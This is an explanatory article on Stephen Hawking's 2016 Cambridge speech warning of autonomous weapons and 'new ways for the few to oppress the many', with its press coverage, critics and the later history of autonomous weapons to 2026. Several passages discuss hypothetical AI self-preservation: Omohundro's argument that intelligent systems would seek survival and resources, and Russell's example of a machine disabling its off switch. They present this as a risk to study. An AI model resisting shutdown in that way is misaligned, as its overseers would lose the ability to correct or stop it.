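# Stephen Hawking's 2016 warning that AI could bring autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many"

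## What Hawking said in Cambridge in October 2016, and how it was reported

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, famous for his work on black holes and his popular books on cosmology. In his last years he also spoke often about artificial intelligence (AI). On 19 October 2016 he gave a speech of about 400 words to open the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new research centre in Cambridge. He said AI would bring dangers such as "powerful autonomous weapons" and "new ways for the few to oppress the many". Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Hawking also said that AI would disrupt the economy and might one day develop a will opposed to ours. Both quotations appear in the full text of the speech, which is included in the University of Cambridge's news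 release for the launch, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*.

Hawking came to AI as a physicist. The author note to a 2014 newspaper article on AI risk by Hawking, Russell and colleagues lists him as director of research in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. Doctors diagnosed him with motor neurone disease in his early twenties and, as the journalist Lucy Ingham wrote in *Stephen Hawking*, expected him to live only a few more years. He died in March 2018 at 76. By 2016 he had long been without his voice because of the disease, and he gave his talks through a speech synthesiser, using text he had written beforehand.

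### The new centre

The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded the centre with a £10 million grant. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) set out the plan in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*: ten years of funding, a lead team in Cambridge under the philosopher Huw Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, and branches at Oxford (led by Nick Bostrom), Imperial College London (Murray Shanahan) and the University of California, Berkeley (Stuart Russell). The proposal came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Ó hÉigeartaigh was its executive director. The new centre's research was to extend beyond such catastrophes. Ten months before Hawking's speech, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned lethal autonomous weapons, the first danger on Hawking's list, as one of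 the near-term problems the centre would consider.

The centre's research began with seven projects over three years. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre* named six of them. One dealt with the prospects for regulating autonomous weapons, and another with the value alignment problem (how to build machines whose goals match human values). The other four covered kinds of intelligence, responsible innovation and policy, AI systems as agents and persons, and how science and value bear on the future of intelligence. The university's release adds a project on trust and transparency, which Adrian Weller led, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre* (2016). None of the seven titles mentions oppression or political power, though the university listed AI's implications for democracy among the centre's topics.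 Stephen Cave, the executive director, told Business Insider that the core team was about 15 people and that he was recruiting about 12 postdoctoral researchers for the first year.

The centre has continued beyond that first phase. Price later counted ten projects, including one on AI and democracy, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. The centre is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a third centre on "human-inspired" AI. Cave has become the centre's academic director and co-directs the institute. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is executive director, according to the institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*. The institute's advertisement for that role, *Research Professor and Executive Director*, described it as one year of part-time cover from January 2026. Google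 DeepMind, Google's AI research company, appointed the centre's associate director, Henry Shevlin, to a new post of "Philosopher" from May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*.

### The speech in order

Hawking opened with a joke that people spend a great deal of time on history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so it was a welcome change that they were studying the future of intelligence. He said human intelligence had produced everything civilisation had achieved, from fire and farming to an understanding of the cosmos.

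Hawking then said he believed there was "no deep difference" between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can. It followed, he said, that computers "can, in theory, emulate human intelligence — and exceed it", and the rest of his argument depends on this step. His premise implies that computers could emulate human intelligence, but the claim that they could exceed it also assumes that human brains are not already close to the limit of what any brain or computer can do. Hawking left that assumption unstated. In its release, the university gave a reason in its own words, which was that machines would be free of biological constraints such as limited memory and slow biochemical processing. Hawking gave no argument for his premise, and "in theory" committed him to no date.

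He was bolder about the pace of research. He said self-driving cars and a computer's victory at Go, a highly complex board game, were signs of what was to come. Investment was pouring in, he said, and the results so far would "surely pale" beside those of the coming decades.

Hawking described the potential benefits of AI before its dangers, and at greater length. He said nobody could predict what people might achieve with their minds "amplified by AI", but perhaps they could undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to the natural world. They would "surely" aim to eradicate disease and poverty, though he did not say whether they would succeed. Creating AI could be "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation", he said, but also its last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

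Hawking named four dangers in three sentences. He said AI "will also bring dangers", such as "powerful autonomous weapons" and "new ways for the few to oppress the many". He then said it "will bring great disruption" to the economy and, further in the future, "could develop a will of its own" that conflicts with ours.

Hawking said AI "will" bring weapons, oppression and economic disruption, but only that it "could", "in the future", develop a will of its own. The danger that best fits a film about killer robots was therefore the one he asserted least firmly. It is also the only one of the four in which the machine is the adversary. With weapons and oppression, people use AI to harm other people, whereas a machine with its own will is close to what researchers call misalignment, an AI system pursuing goals that its makers or users did not intend.

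Strictly, Hawking said that AI "will" bring dangers, and he gave weapons and oppression as examples. New ways to oppress people are only a means, and he did not predict that anyone would use them, or how widely. Nor did he say whether "the few" were governments, companies, owners of the technology or somebody else. Only in the sentence about the economy did he forecast an outcome outright, and he gave no figure or date for it.

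Hawking ended by predicting that powerful AI would prove "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", though he added that "we do not yet know which". He said this uncertainty was why he and "a few others" had called for more research in 2014. He most likely meant the 2014 article, whose co-author Russell led the new centre's Berkeley branch. He was "very glad that someone was listening to me", and he called the centre's research crucial to the future of civilisation and of the species. Research was the only remedy he proposed that evening, although a year earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

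There is little doubt about the wording of the speech. The centre's transcript, Hawking's *LCFI Launch* (2016), matches the university's word for word. The Long and Short, a magazine from the innovation foundation Nesta, printed the full speech the next day as *Every aspect of our lives will be transformed* (2016), which differs from the other two versions only in punctuation.

### The press reports

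The university's release gave reporters a selective account of the speech. It set the oppression line near the top as a display quotation and repeated it in the body. The news text above the transcript doesn't mention the economy or a machine with a will of its own. It also puts the sentence about amplified minds after the dangers, reversing Hawking's order. City AM's *Stephen Hawking* ran the quotation joined in the same way, under a calm headline about the importance of AI research. ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* advised readers to "run for the hills" and then quoted the oppression line and most of the benefits.

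BBC News' *Stephen Hawking* included the warnings about autonomous weapons, economic disruption and machines with a will of their own, but left out the line about oppression. It presented a choice between killer robots and practical problems such as how to program driverless cars, and did not mention AI as an instrument of power. That omission was unusual. More reports left economic disruption out of Hawking's warnings, including those in City AM, ShortList, RT and the American edition of the International Business Times. The news agency AFP's report, *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub* (Guihaire, 2016), included all four dangers and omitted only the word "great" before "disruption". The Guardian also reported the event.

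Several outlets presented Hawking's either/or verdict as a warning of disaster. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* ran under a headline that AI could be "the greatest disaster in human history". Hawking did not use the word "disaster", but it is a fair paraphrase of the negative half of his verdict, and the line under the headline included the positive half. The NZ Herald opened similarly, with "the biggest disaster in humanity's history", and later accurately quoted his line about "new ways for the few to oppress the many".

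The Independent's report also contains a smaller error. It leaves out "Perhaps" from Hawking's sentence about repairing the damage of industrialisation, so he appears to say with certainty that "we will be able to undo some of the damage". A day later AI Business' *Stephen Hawking* (2016), which credited The Independent, copied the altered sentence and removed the ellipsis that had shown a cut just before it. It also said Hawking's most serious concern was AI in the hands of the "wrong people", a phrase it put in quotation marks although it does not appear in the speech.

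The Russian state broadcaster RT distorted the warning most. In *Robots could be the worst thing ever for humanity, warns Stephen Hawking*, it reported that he had predicted robots could develop powerful autonomous weapons or new methods to "oppress the many". Hawking named "the few" as the oppressors. By replacing them with robots, RT turned a warning about people who hold power over others into a second warning about rebellious machines. It also softened his "will" to "could" and quoted his verdict without his admission that nobody yet knows the outcome.

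The NZ Herald, the International Business Times and its British edition, in *Stephen Hawking is really worried about artificial intelligence*, printed that admission as "We do not know which". Hawking almost certainly said "yet". The word appears in both official transcripts, The Independent, City AM and the page for the broadcaster's own video of the speech, BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI*. The University of Cambridge (2016) had also issued the line with "yet" in a notice the day before the launch. The word matters to the argument because it implies that people may come to know the outcome, and the next sentence of the speech ("That is why") gives this as the reason for funding research.

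The International Business Times called these predictions "far more optimistic" than Hawking's earlier ones, though The Independent drew its alarming headline from the same remarks. The optimistic reading has some support, since Hawking spent more words on the benefits than on the dangers.

### Margaret Boden's disagreement

The other notable speaker that evening was Margaret Boden, research professor of cognitive science at the University of Sussex and a member of the centre's advisory board. She had worked on AI for about half a century. The University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025) recounts that she played a central part in founding the university's Cognitive Studies Programme in the early 1970s. Her official statement in the university's release was mild. She called AI "hugely exciting" but said its limitations presented "grave dangers given uncritical use". Her emphasis was on people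 who trust machines that fall short of human abilities, while Hawking worried about machines that exceed them.

She was more direct with BBC News. She was troubled by the enthusiasm, already present at least in Japan, for using robots to look after elderly and sick people. Society would have to ask whether that was dehumanising. "I'm scared of that," she said. She was not worrying about imminent extinction, and she was less convinced than Hawking that AI was advancing very quickly.

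Boden gave her reasons over the next two years. In her Robohub article *Artificial intelligence* (2017), she called artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, "still a pipe dream". She wrote that if a computer companion told a lonely person it was sorry, the words would be "literally meaningless", and she asked what harm such comfort would do to human dignity. She told O'Connell (2017), in *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*, that she doubted general intelligence would arrive within the century but still saw "huge dangers".

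Her list of those dangers overlaps substantially with Hawking's. The Robohub article lists weapons that might come to choose their own targets, professionals losing their jobs, and governments and multinational companies gaining access to more personal data. The last is similar to Hawking's warning about oppression, but narrower and more concrete. So they disagreed mainly about the fourth danger and about timing.

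On the fourth danger, Boden (2018) argued in *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* that robots would not take over because they would not be intelligent enough and would not want to: "They don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do." If Hawking's "will of its own" means desires like a person's, this is a direct reply. But she added that machines, in trying to solve the problems people set them, "might come up with solutions which don't suit us". She thus accepted that what a machine does can conflict with what people want even if the machine has no desires, which brings her nearer to Hawking than her remarks at the launch suggest.

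## How the wording developed in Hawking's statements, 2014 to 2018

Two and a half years before the Cambridge speech, Hawking had used its structure and several of its best-known phrases in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote the article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent published it on 1 May 2014, while the film *Transcendence*, about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas. The article does not include the oppression line, which Hawking added later and used in only some of the speeches that followed.

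### The 2014 article and the Cambridge speech

In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Martin Ford asked Russell how the article came about. Russell said an American radio network had wanted to interview him about the film, which he had not seen, so he watched it during a stopover in Boston. Johnny Depp plays an AI professor whom a terrorist shoots, and the film shows the Berkeley computer science department, where Russell worked. Russell remembered shrinking down in his seat. He said the resulting article was "at least superficially, a review of the movie", but was really about how people could lose control of their future to machines.

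The wording of the article and the speech compares as follows.

| Subject | 2014 article | Cambridge speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recent landmarks | Self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, digital assistants such as Siri | Self-driving cars, a computer's win at Go |
| These landmarks beside the coming decades | "will probably pale" | "will surely pale" |
| Success in creating AI | "would be the biggest event in human history" | "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation" |
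| The risk | "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks" | "could also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks" |
| Weapons | Militaries "are considering" systems that choose and eliminate targets | "powerful autonomous weapons" |
| Economy | AI "may" bring "both great wealth and great dislocation" | AI "will bring great disruption" |
| People's use of AI | Short-term impact "depends on who controls it" | "new ways for the few to oppress the many" |
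| Loss of control | Long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all" | AI "could develop a will of its own" |
| Verdict | "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history" | "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity" |

The phrase "ever to happen to humanity" also dates from 2014. It appears in an earlier version of the article, which the Huffington Post ran that April and the blogger Eugene Wei excerpted in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

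Hawking's wording became more certain on some points and less certain on others. The change from "would be" to "could be" the biggest event probably wasn't a change of mind, because *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, the AI chapter of his last book, uses "would be" again. On the economy he became firmer and gloomier. He changed the "may" of 2014 to "will", and the sentence no longer included "great wealth" alongside the dislocation.

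Hawking's statements about AI's overall effect became more certain over time. In 2014 AI was "potentially" the best or worst thing, in October 2015 it was "likely to be either", and in Cambridge it "will be either". He never explained why AI couldn't do a great deal of both good and harm. The 2014 economic forecast, which included both wealth and dislocation, described such a mixed result.

The article also gives a reason, missing from the speech, to think that human brains are not already near the limit. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that no physical law prevents particles from performing more advanced computations than the particles in a human brain do. They added that, as the mathematician Irving Good realised in 1965, machines of superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. The physical argument shows only that such machines are possible, not how hard they are to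 build, and the self-improvement Good described starts only after somebody has built one.

The 2014 remark closest to the oppression line is that AI's short-term impact "depends on who controls it". This is much weaker, because it leaves open whether few or many people will have control and whether they will do good or harm. In Cambridge, Hawking warned specifically of a few people using their control against everyone else.

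Three of the 2014 article's four authors were physicists, and Ford remarked to Russell that he was the only computer scientist among them. Russell co-wrote the leading AI textbook, which more than 1,300 universities and colleges use, so the worry about control had support from inside the field. That makes it a weak objection to the article that Hawking was speaking outside his field. When Ford pointed out that many prominent AI researchers were dismissive of the worry, Russell replied that he had collected 25 to 30 of their arguments and that none of them made sense. One was that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. Russell compared this to claiming that beating the program AlphaZero at Go is no problem because "you just put the white pieces in the right place".

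The oppression line isn't in the article Russell co-wrote, so his co-authorship doesn't support it. Expertise in AI also matters less for that line, because whether owners share their wealth or rulers use a technology against their citizens is a question of economics and politics, and neither man was a specialist in those. Russell did express a similar worry, telling Ford that the worst economic outcome would be a world where super-rich people own the robots and AI systems, servants work for them, and everybody else does nothing.

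### Who "the few" were

Hawking's other statements between 2015 and 2017 are the best guide to whom he meant, and they point to more than one group.

The earliest of these statements dates from October 2015, when Hawking answered questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers about AI. One user asked whether automation would cause mass unemployment. Hawking replied that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome depends on how wealth is distributed. Everyone could live in "luxurious leisure" if the wealth is shared, or most people could end up "miserably poor" if "the machine-owners successfully lobby against wealth redistribution". He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome. In this answer, the few harm the many through political influence, and the technology matters because it removes the owners' need for workers.

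Hawking (2016) returned to the subject six weeks after the Cambridge speech, following Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election, in a Guardian column titled *This is the most dangerous time for our planet*. He wrote that AI would probably extend job losses "deep into the middle classes", leaving only "the most caring, creative or supervisory roles". He said the internet allowed "very small groups of individuals" to make enormous profits while employing very few people, which he called inevitable, and progress, but also "socially destructive". He counted himself among the elites that voters had rejected, and wrote that the world's leaders "have failed and are failing the many" and that resources were "increasingly concentrated in the hands of a few". This wording is the closest match to the oppression line in any of these statements.

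Rob Price reported on the column in *This will be the impact of automation and AI on jobs*, which the World Economic Forum republished. He contrasted the column with Hawking's earlier fear that AI might overtake and replace humans. The contrast is fair, but Hawking had already expressed the economic worry before 2016, in his Reddit answer.

Hawking brought governments into his warning in an interview with The Times of London in March 2017. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking calls for ‘world government’ to stop a robot uprising* quotes him as saying that people needed to identify threats such as AI sooner and act "before they get out of control", which "might mean some form of world government". He added that such a government "might become a tyranny". Among the experts the Monitor asked to respond, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought "much improved global governance" might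 be necessary. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, saw no sound basis for expecting machine intelligence to accelerate suddenly. But he expected that AI might increase inequality by raising the returns to owners of capital and to some highly skilled workers, which is close to Hawking's point about machine-owners.

The following month an investor asked Hawking directly about human power. In *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's latest speech"), Hawking (2017) addressed the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing by video and then answered questions. Kai-Fu Lee, chief executive of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, said the large internet companies held huge databases, could not discipline themselves when so much money was at stake, and might leave small companies unable to innovate. Lee said that Hawking often spoke of restraining AI but that restraining humans was much harder, and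 he asked what anyone could do about these companies.

Hawking replied mildly that, as he understood it, the companies used the data only for statistical purposes, though he thought any use of personal information "should be banned". He suggested encrypting everything on the internet with quantum cryptography so that the companies could not read it in a reasonable time, and added that the security services would object. His answer covered privacy but not market power, which Lee had also asked about. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in the UC Davis Law Review the same year, explained how protecting privacy can conflict with limiting market power. He wrote that a group of firms "fewer than a human has fingers" held vastly more data than anyone else, and that such firms cite their customers' privacy as a reason not to share it. Stricter privacy rules could therefore protect the dominant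 companies from competitors. The more useful part of Hawking's answer is his remark about the security services, because there he acknowledged that states also want to read people's data.

Owners of technology are the best-supported reading of "the few", since Hawking wrote about them a year before the Cambridge speech and again six weeks after it. But the speech suggests a broader meaning, because Hawking mentioned oppression in the same sentence as autonomous weapons and dealt with the economy in a separate one. "Oppress" is also a stronger word than any he used about employers or internet companies, and the 2015 weapons letter, which he had signed, mentioned dictators. Russell later told Ford that autonomous weapons could give a small group that kind of power because they need no individual supervision, so "five guys in a control room" could launch ten million of them. "The few" most likely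 covered anyone whom AI would free from depending on large numbers of other people as workers or soldiers.

### What "a will of its own" meant

Hawking's Reddit answers suggest that by a machine with "a will of its own" he meant one whose goals might differ from people's, rather than one with consciousness or desires. A teacher of AI wrote that the media exaggerated the danger of "evil AI", since software has no motives and only optimises a function that people wrote. Hawking agreed about the media. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he replied, in the answers that Tegmark reprinted. A superintelligent system would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared this to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric dam.

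A biologist then asked why a machine would compete with humans. Living things compete because natural selection has favoured those that survive and reproduce, but natural selection has not shaped AI. Hawking accepted that a designed system could in principle have any goal, but he answered with an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Whatever a system's goal, it is more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist and has more resources. An extremely intelligent system would therefore probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, and it might take those resources from people. The conflict Hawking described in Cambridge can arise this way even if nobody designs the machine to seek power.

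Russell gave Ford an everyday example. A sufficiently intelligent machine whose only objective is to fetch the coffee will disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose such a machine assigns equal probability to a plan being worth 10 points or minus 6 points to its user. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the machine lets a well-informed user decide, the user will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, for an average of 5 points, so the machine does best by leaving the switch alone. Once it is certain that the plan is good, however, it gains nothing by letting the user decide and no longer has this reason to leave the switch alone. The example also assumes that the user judges correctly.

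Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can plan ahead and understand how people's actions affect the systems' chances of success. Hawking said "probably", and he was speaking of extremely intelligent machines. Neither claim gives a reason to expect this behaviour from every program with a goal.

The most direct attack on Hawking's reasoning came from Mark Bishop, in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. Bishop, an AI researcher at Goldsmiths, University of London, was replying to Hawking's remark in late 2014 that AI "would take off on its own" and that humans "would be superseded". He gave three reasons why computation could never reproduce a human mind:

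- **Understanding.** In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, somebody who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. The answers are right, but the person understands none of them, and Searle held that a computer is in the same position.
- **Consciousness.** Bishop argued that if running a program made a robot conscious, then consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in a cup of tea. Anyone who finds that absurd must reject conscious machines.
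- **Mathematical insight.** The physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians see the truth of some proofs in a way that no algorithm can match.

If Bishop is right, Hawking's premise that there is "no deep difference" between brain and computer is false. Hawking gave no argument for it in Cambridge. In Beijing he said that computers' victories at chess and Go showed there was no essential difference, contrary to Penrose's view, but this argument is weak because a win at Go shows only that a machine can play Go. *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* gives a better argument. Hawking wrote there that an earthworm's brain works much as a computer does, and that evolution implies no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a human's. Bishop would deny the first step, and the second is open to challenge because a long series of small changes can produce abilities that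 were not there at the start.

The danger doesn't depend on the premise, however. The arguments about understanding and consciousness concern what goes on inside a machine, but a program could plan well without understanding anything, and could disable its off switch without feeling any wish to live. Penrose's argument, by contrast, would limit what machines can do, but a system could lack a mathematician's insight and still outmanoeuvre people in finance, politics or war. Bishop granted that AI might threaten humanity's existence "without ever having to imagine that it will become more intelligent than us". He feared that poorly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis when they face one another. So his objection weakens Hawking's reasoning, and any reading of "will" as conscious desire, more than it weakens the warning itself.

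### From Beijing to the last book

The published text of the Beijing speech contains much of the Cambridge speech but not the line about oppression. In Cambridge, Hawking followed the words "unless we learn how to avoid the risks" immediately with autonomous weapons and oppression. In Beijing, he followed them with his earlier warning that full AI could "spell the end of the human race", to which he added "such as the ultimate use of powerful autonomous weapons", and then turned to nuclear arms. The English text has transcription errors, including "days topic" for "dystopic", but the Chinese translation printed alongside it also lacks the line about oppression.

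The sentences about economic disruption and a will of its own remain but now directly follow a passage Hawking first used in 2014, in which humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", can't compete with self-improving machines. "It will bring great disruption to our economy" is an odd anticlimax after the replacement of the human race.

In Beijing, Hawking did list lethal autonomous weapons among his short-term concerns. He asked whether governments should ban them, how to define autonomy, and who should be blamed for misuse or malfunction if the weapons remained legal. He also mentioned AI's growing ability "to interpret large surveillance datasets", which he presented as a privacy concern without saying who might be watching whom.

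Hawking repeated the oppression warning on 6 November 2017, in a video address to the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Lucy Ingham quoted long passages of the speech in *The Rise of Powerful AI*. Hawking had combined the Cambridge and Beijing texts and changed some of the wording. He said AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation "or the worst", where in Cambridge he had said "the last". He used the present tense to say that AI "brings" dangers such as autonomous weapons and new ways for the few to oppress the many. He now said that AI "could", rather than "will", bring economic disruption, and he described the machine's conflicting will as one "which could destroy us". He took the fear that clever machines would "swiftly destroy millions of jobs" from the Beijing text.

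His remedies also changed. Hawking asked only for research in Cambridge, called for support for international treaties in Beijing, and recommended "best practice and effective management" in every area of AI development in Lisbon. Good management helps to prevent accidents, but it does little to stop the few from oppressing the many, because an oppressor may manage AI very well. The most relevant remedy in these statements is in the Guardian column, where he wrote that people would have to "learn to share far more than at present".

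People sometimes date the quotation to 2017 because Hawking repeated it in his Lisbon speech that year. Fortune's Hallie Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill*, quoted the oppression line the day after the speech without mentioning that Hawking had used it before, so readers would naturally take it as new. But the University of Cambridge had printed the same words more than a year earlier. The surrounding text usually shows which speech a quotation comes from. Hawking said "AI will also bring dangers" in Cambridge in 2016 and "It brings dangers" in Lisbon in 2017.

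Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, was completed by his family and colleagues and came out in October 2018, seven months after his death. Its AI chapter, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, draws on nearly all his earlier statements. The ant analogy and the phrase "a will of its own" appear only a few paragraphs apart, which supports reading the "will" as a conflict of goals. Autonomous weapons get a separate paragraph. The chapter also includes the words "it will also bring dangers", which introduced the oppression line in Cambridge, but it follows them with the passage about slow biological evolution and omits the oppression line.

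The economic forecast changed from "great wealth and great dislocation" in the 2014 article to AI automating jobs "to bring both great prosperity and equality" in the chapter. This contradicts what Hawking wrote about machine-owners in 2015 and about inequality in 2016. The printed word is "equality", though "inequality" would fit both the sentence and his earlier views better. A few lines later, the chapter repeats the 2014 sentence that AI's short-term impact "depends on who controls it".

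## Autonomous weapons from the 2015 open letter to 2026

Autonomous weapons were the first danger Hawking named in Cambridge, and much of the dispute over whether that warning has come true depends on which systems count as autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, whereas a decision-support system proposes or ranks targets and a person decides whether to attack. For example, a drone that searches a stretch of road and dives on whatever its software classifies as a tank is an autonomous weapon, while a program that gives an officer a list of suspected tanks is a decision-support system, even if the officer approves the whole list in a few minutes.

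The distinction depends only on who or what picks the target, so a weapon can be autonomous with very little AI. In 2015 Human Rights Watch said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but it counted the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, as prototypes already in service (Common Dreams, 2015).

### The argument Hawking signed

AI researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference in Buenos Aires in late July 2015, and it has since gathered more than 34,000 signatures. Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board. CSER, the Cambridge centre that proposed the Leverhulme Centre, listed him among the first signatories with Huw Price and Stuart Russell. The British campaign group Article 36 reported in *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned* that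 the institute coordinated the letter and the political scientist Heather Roff helped to draft it. The letter's wording is therefore weaker evidence of Hawking's own thinking than his speeches are, though he later repeated its main points.

The signatories argued in five steps:

1. AI had made autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades".
2. If any major military power pressed ahead with them, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable".
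3. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
4. Weapons that common would sooner or later reach the black market, and from there terrorists, warlords and dictators who wanted tighter control of their people.
5. Such buyers would find them ideal for assassinations, for subduing populations and for killing members of a chosen ethnic group.

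The argument depends most on its third step. Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons by watching uranium and plutonium. But an armed drone that finds its own targets needs a small aircraft, a camera, a chip, software and an explosive, and civilians buy all of these except the explosive. The signatories gave no reason for the second step, though the obvious one is that no army wants to face a faster enemy with slower weapons.

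Cheap parts also make the ban that the signatories wanted harder to enforce. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which left out cruise missiles and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. But a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, and an inspector looking at the aircraft might see no difference. The signatories cited the treaties on chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons as precedents. Chemical weapons are the best comparison, since their ingredients are also common. Most states have kept to that ban, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining it.

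Hawking returned to the subject in an interview with the broadcaster Larry King in June 2016, four months before the Cambridge speech. According to GeekWire, he said that governments "seem to be engaged in an AI arms race" and that projects directly benefiting people, such as better medical screening, seemed a lower priority for funding. This went further than the letter, whose signatories still hoped to prevent the race. His last book again described the race as not yet started. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, he wrote that militaries were "considering starting" one, wording close to that of the 2014 article, and that the best time to stop it "is now".

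In the book, Hawking also made an argument that is missing from the letter. He recalled the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and largely recovered within the hour, and asked what a computer-triggered crash would look like "in the defence arena". US regulators traced the crash to one fund's very large automated sell order, which other firms' trading programs reacted to faster than people could follow. Two sides' autonomous weapons could react to each other in the same way and start a battle that neither government had ordered. This could happen without a terrorist or dictator, between two careful states with well-made weapons. It would be worse than the flash crash because a missile strike cannot be undone, whereas exchanges cancelled many of the strangest trades afterwards.

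### The case that such weapons could reduce error

Two days after the letter came out, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington, published a reply, *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015). It argued that machines do not suffer from fatigue or combat stress, which cloud soldiers' judgement, and that a well-constrained weapon could follow the rules of engagement strictly. Such a weapon might operate only for a limited time, or only in places without civilians, such as underwater, and it might attack only military hardware. Governments would also have to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, keep meaningful human control, test the weapons in realistic conditions and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

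In principle, this is close to what the signatories wanted, since they too objected only to offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. The disagreement is over whether competing states would accept the limits and keep to them. CNAS gave no reason to think they would, beyond a call for "careful stewardship". It also did not answer the fourth step of the letter's argument, because a limit that the US Navy programs into its own weapons would not restrain a warlord who has bought someone else's.

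### What armed forces have used

The first widely reported case comes from a March 2021 report by the UN Security Council's panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that when Tripoli government forces pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020, armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons hunted the troops down. It gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as an example of the autonomous weapons, and said operators had programmed these weapons to attack without needing a data link.

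The panel's evidence is not enough to support newspaper claims that this was the first time a machine had killed people without a human decision. The panel did not identify a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or a person whom one had killed, and the "or" makes it unclear which weapon did what. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone cannot attack unless an operator orders it to. The case shows that a weapon with an advertised autonomous mode was in a civil war by 2020, but it is unknown whether a person decided to attack.

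Both sides in the war in Ukraine jam the radio links through which pilots steer small attack drones. Engineers responded with software that guides the drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video image, and the drone then follows it and strikes even if the link fails. Because a person has chosen the target, this common kind of self-guiding drone is not an autonomous weapon by the definition above, but a drone that flies to an area and picks a vehicle by itself would be.

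The evidence for that second kind comes from several sources but has little detail. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armed forces were now deploying autonomous weapons, and gave Ukraine as its example. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), gave the activists' more exact view that drones able to strike independently had been used in "select instances" but not rolled out widely. The activists want a ban and would gain from claiming wider use, so their modest estimate deserves some trust. A precise count is unlikely because the wreck of a drone seldom shows whether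 a pilot or a program chose the target.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 involved the largest known use of AI in choosing targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the US military used Maven, a decision-support system for targeting made by the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

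The cause of the Minab strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven was reportedly running Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

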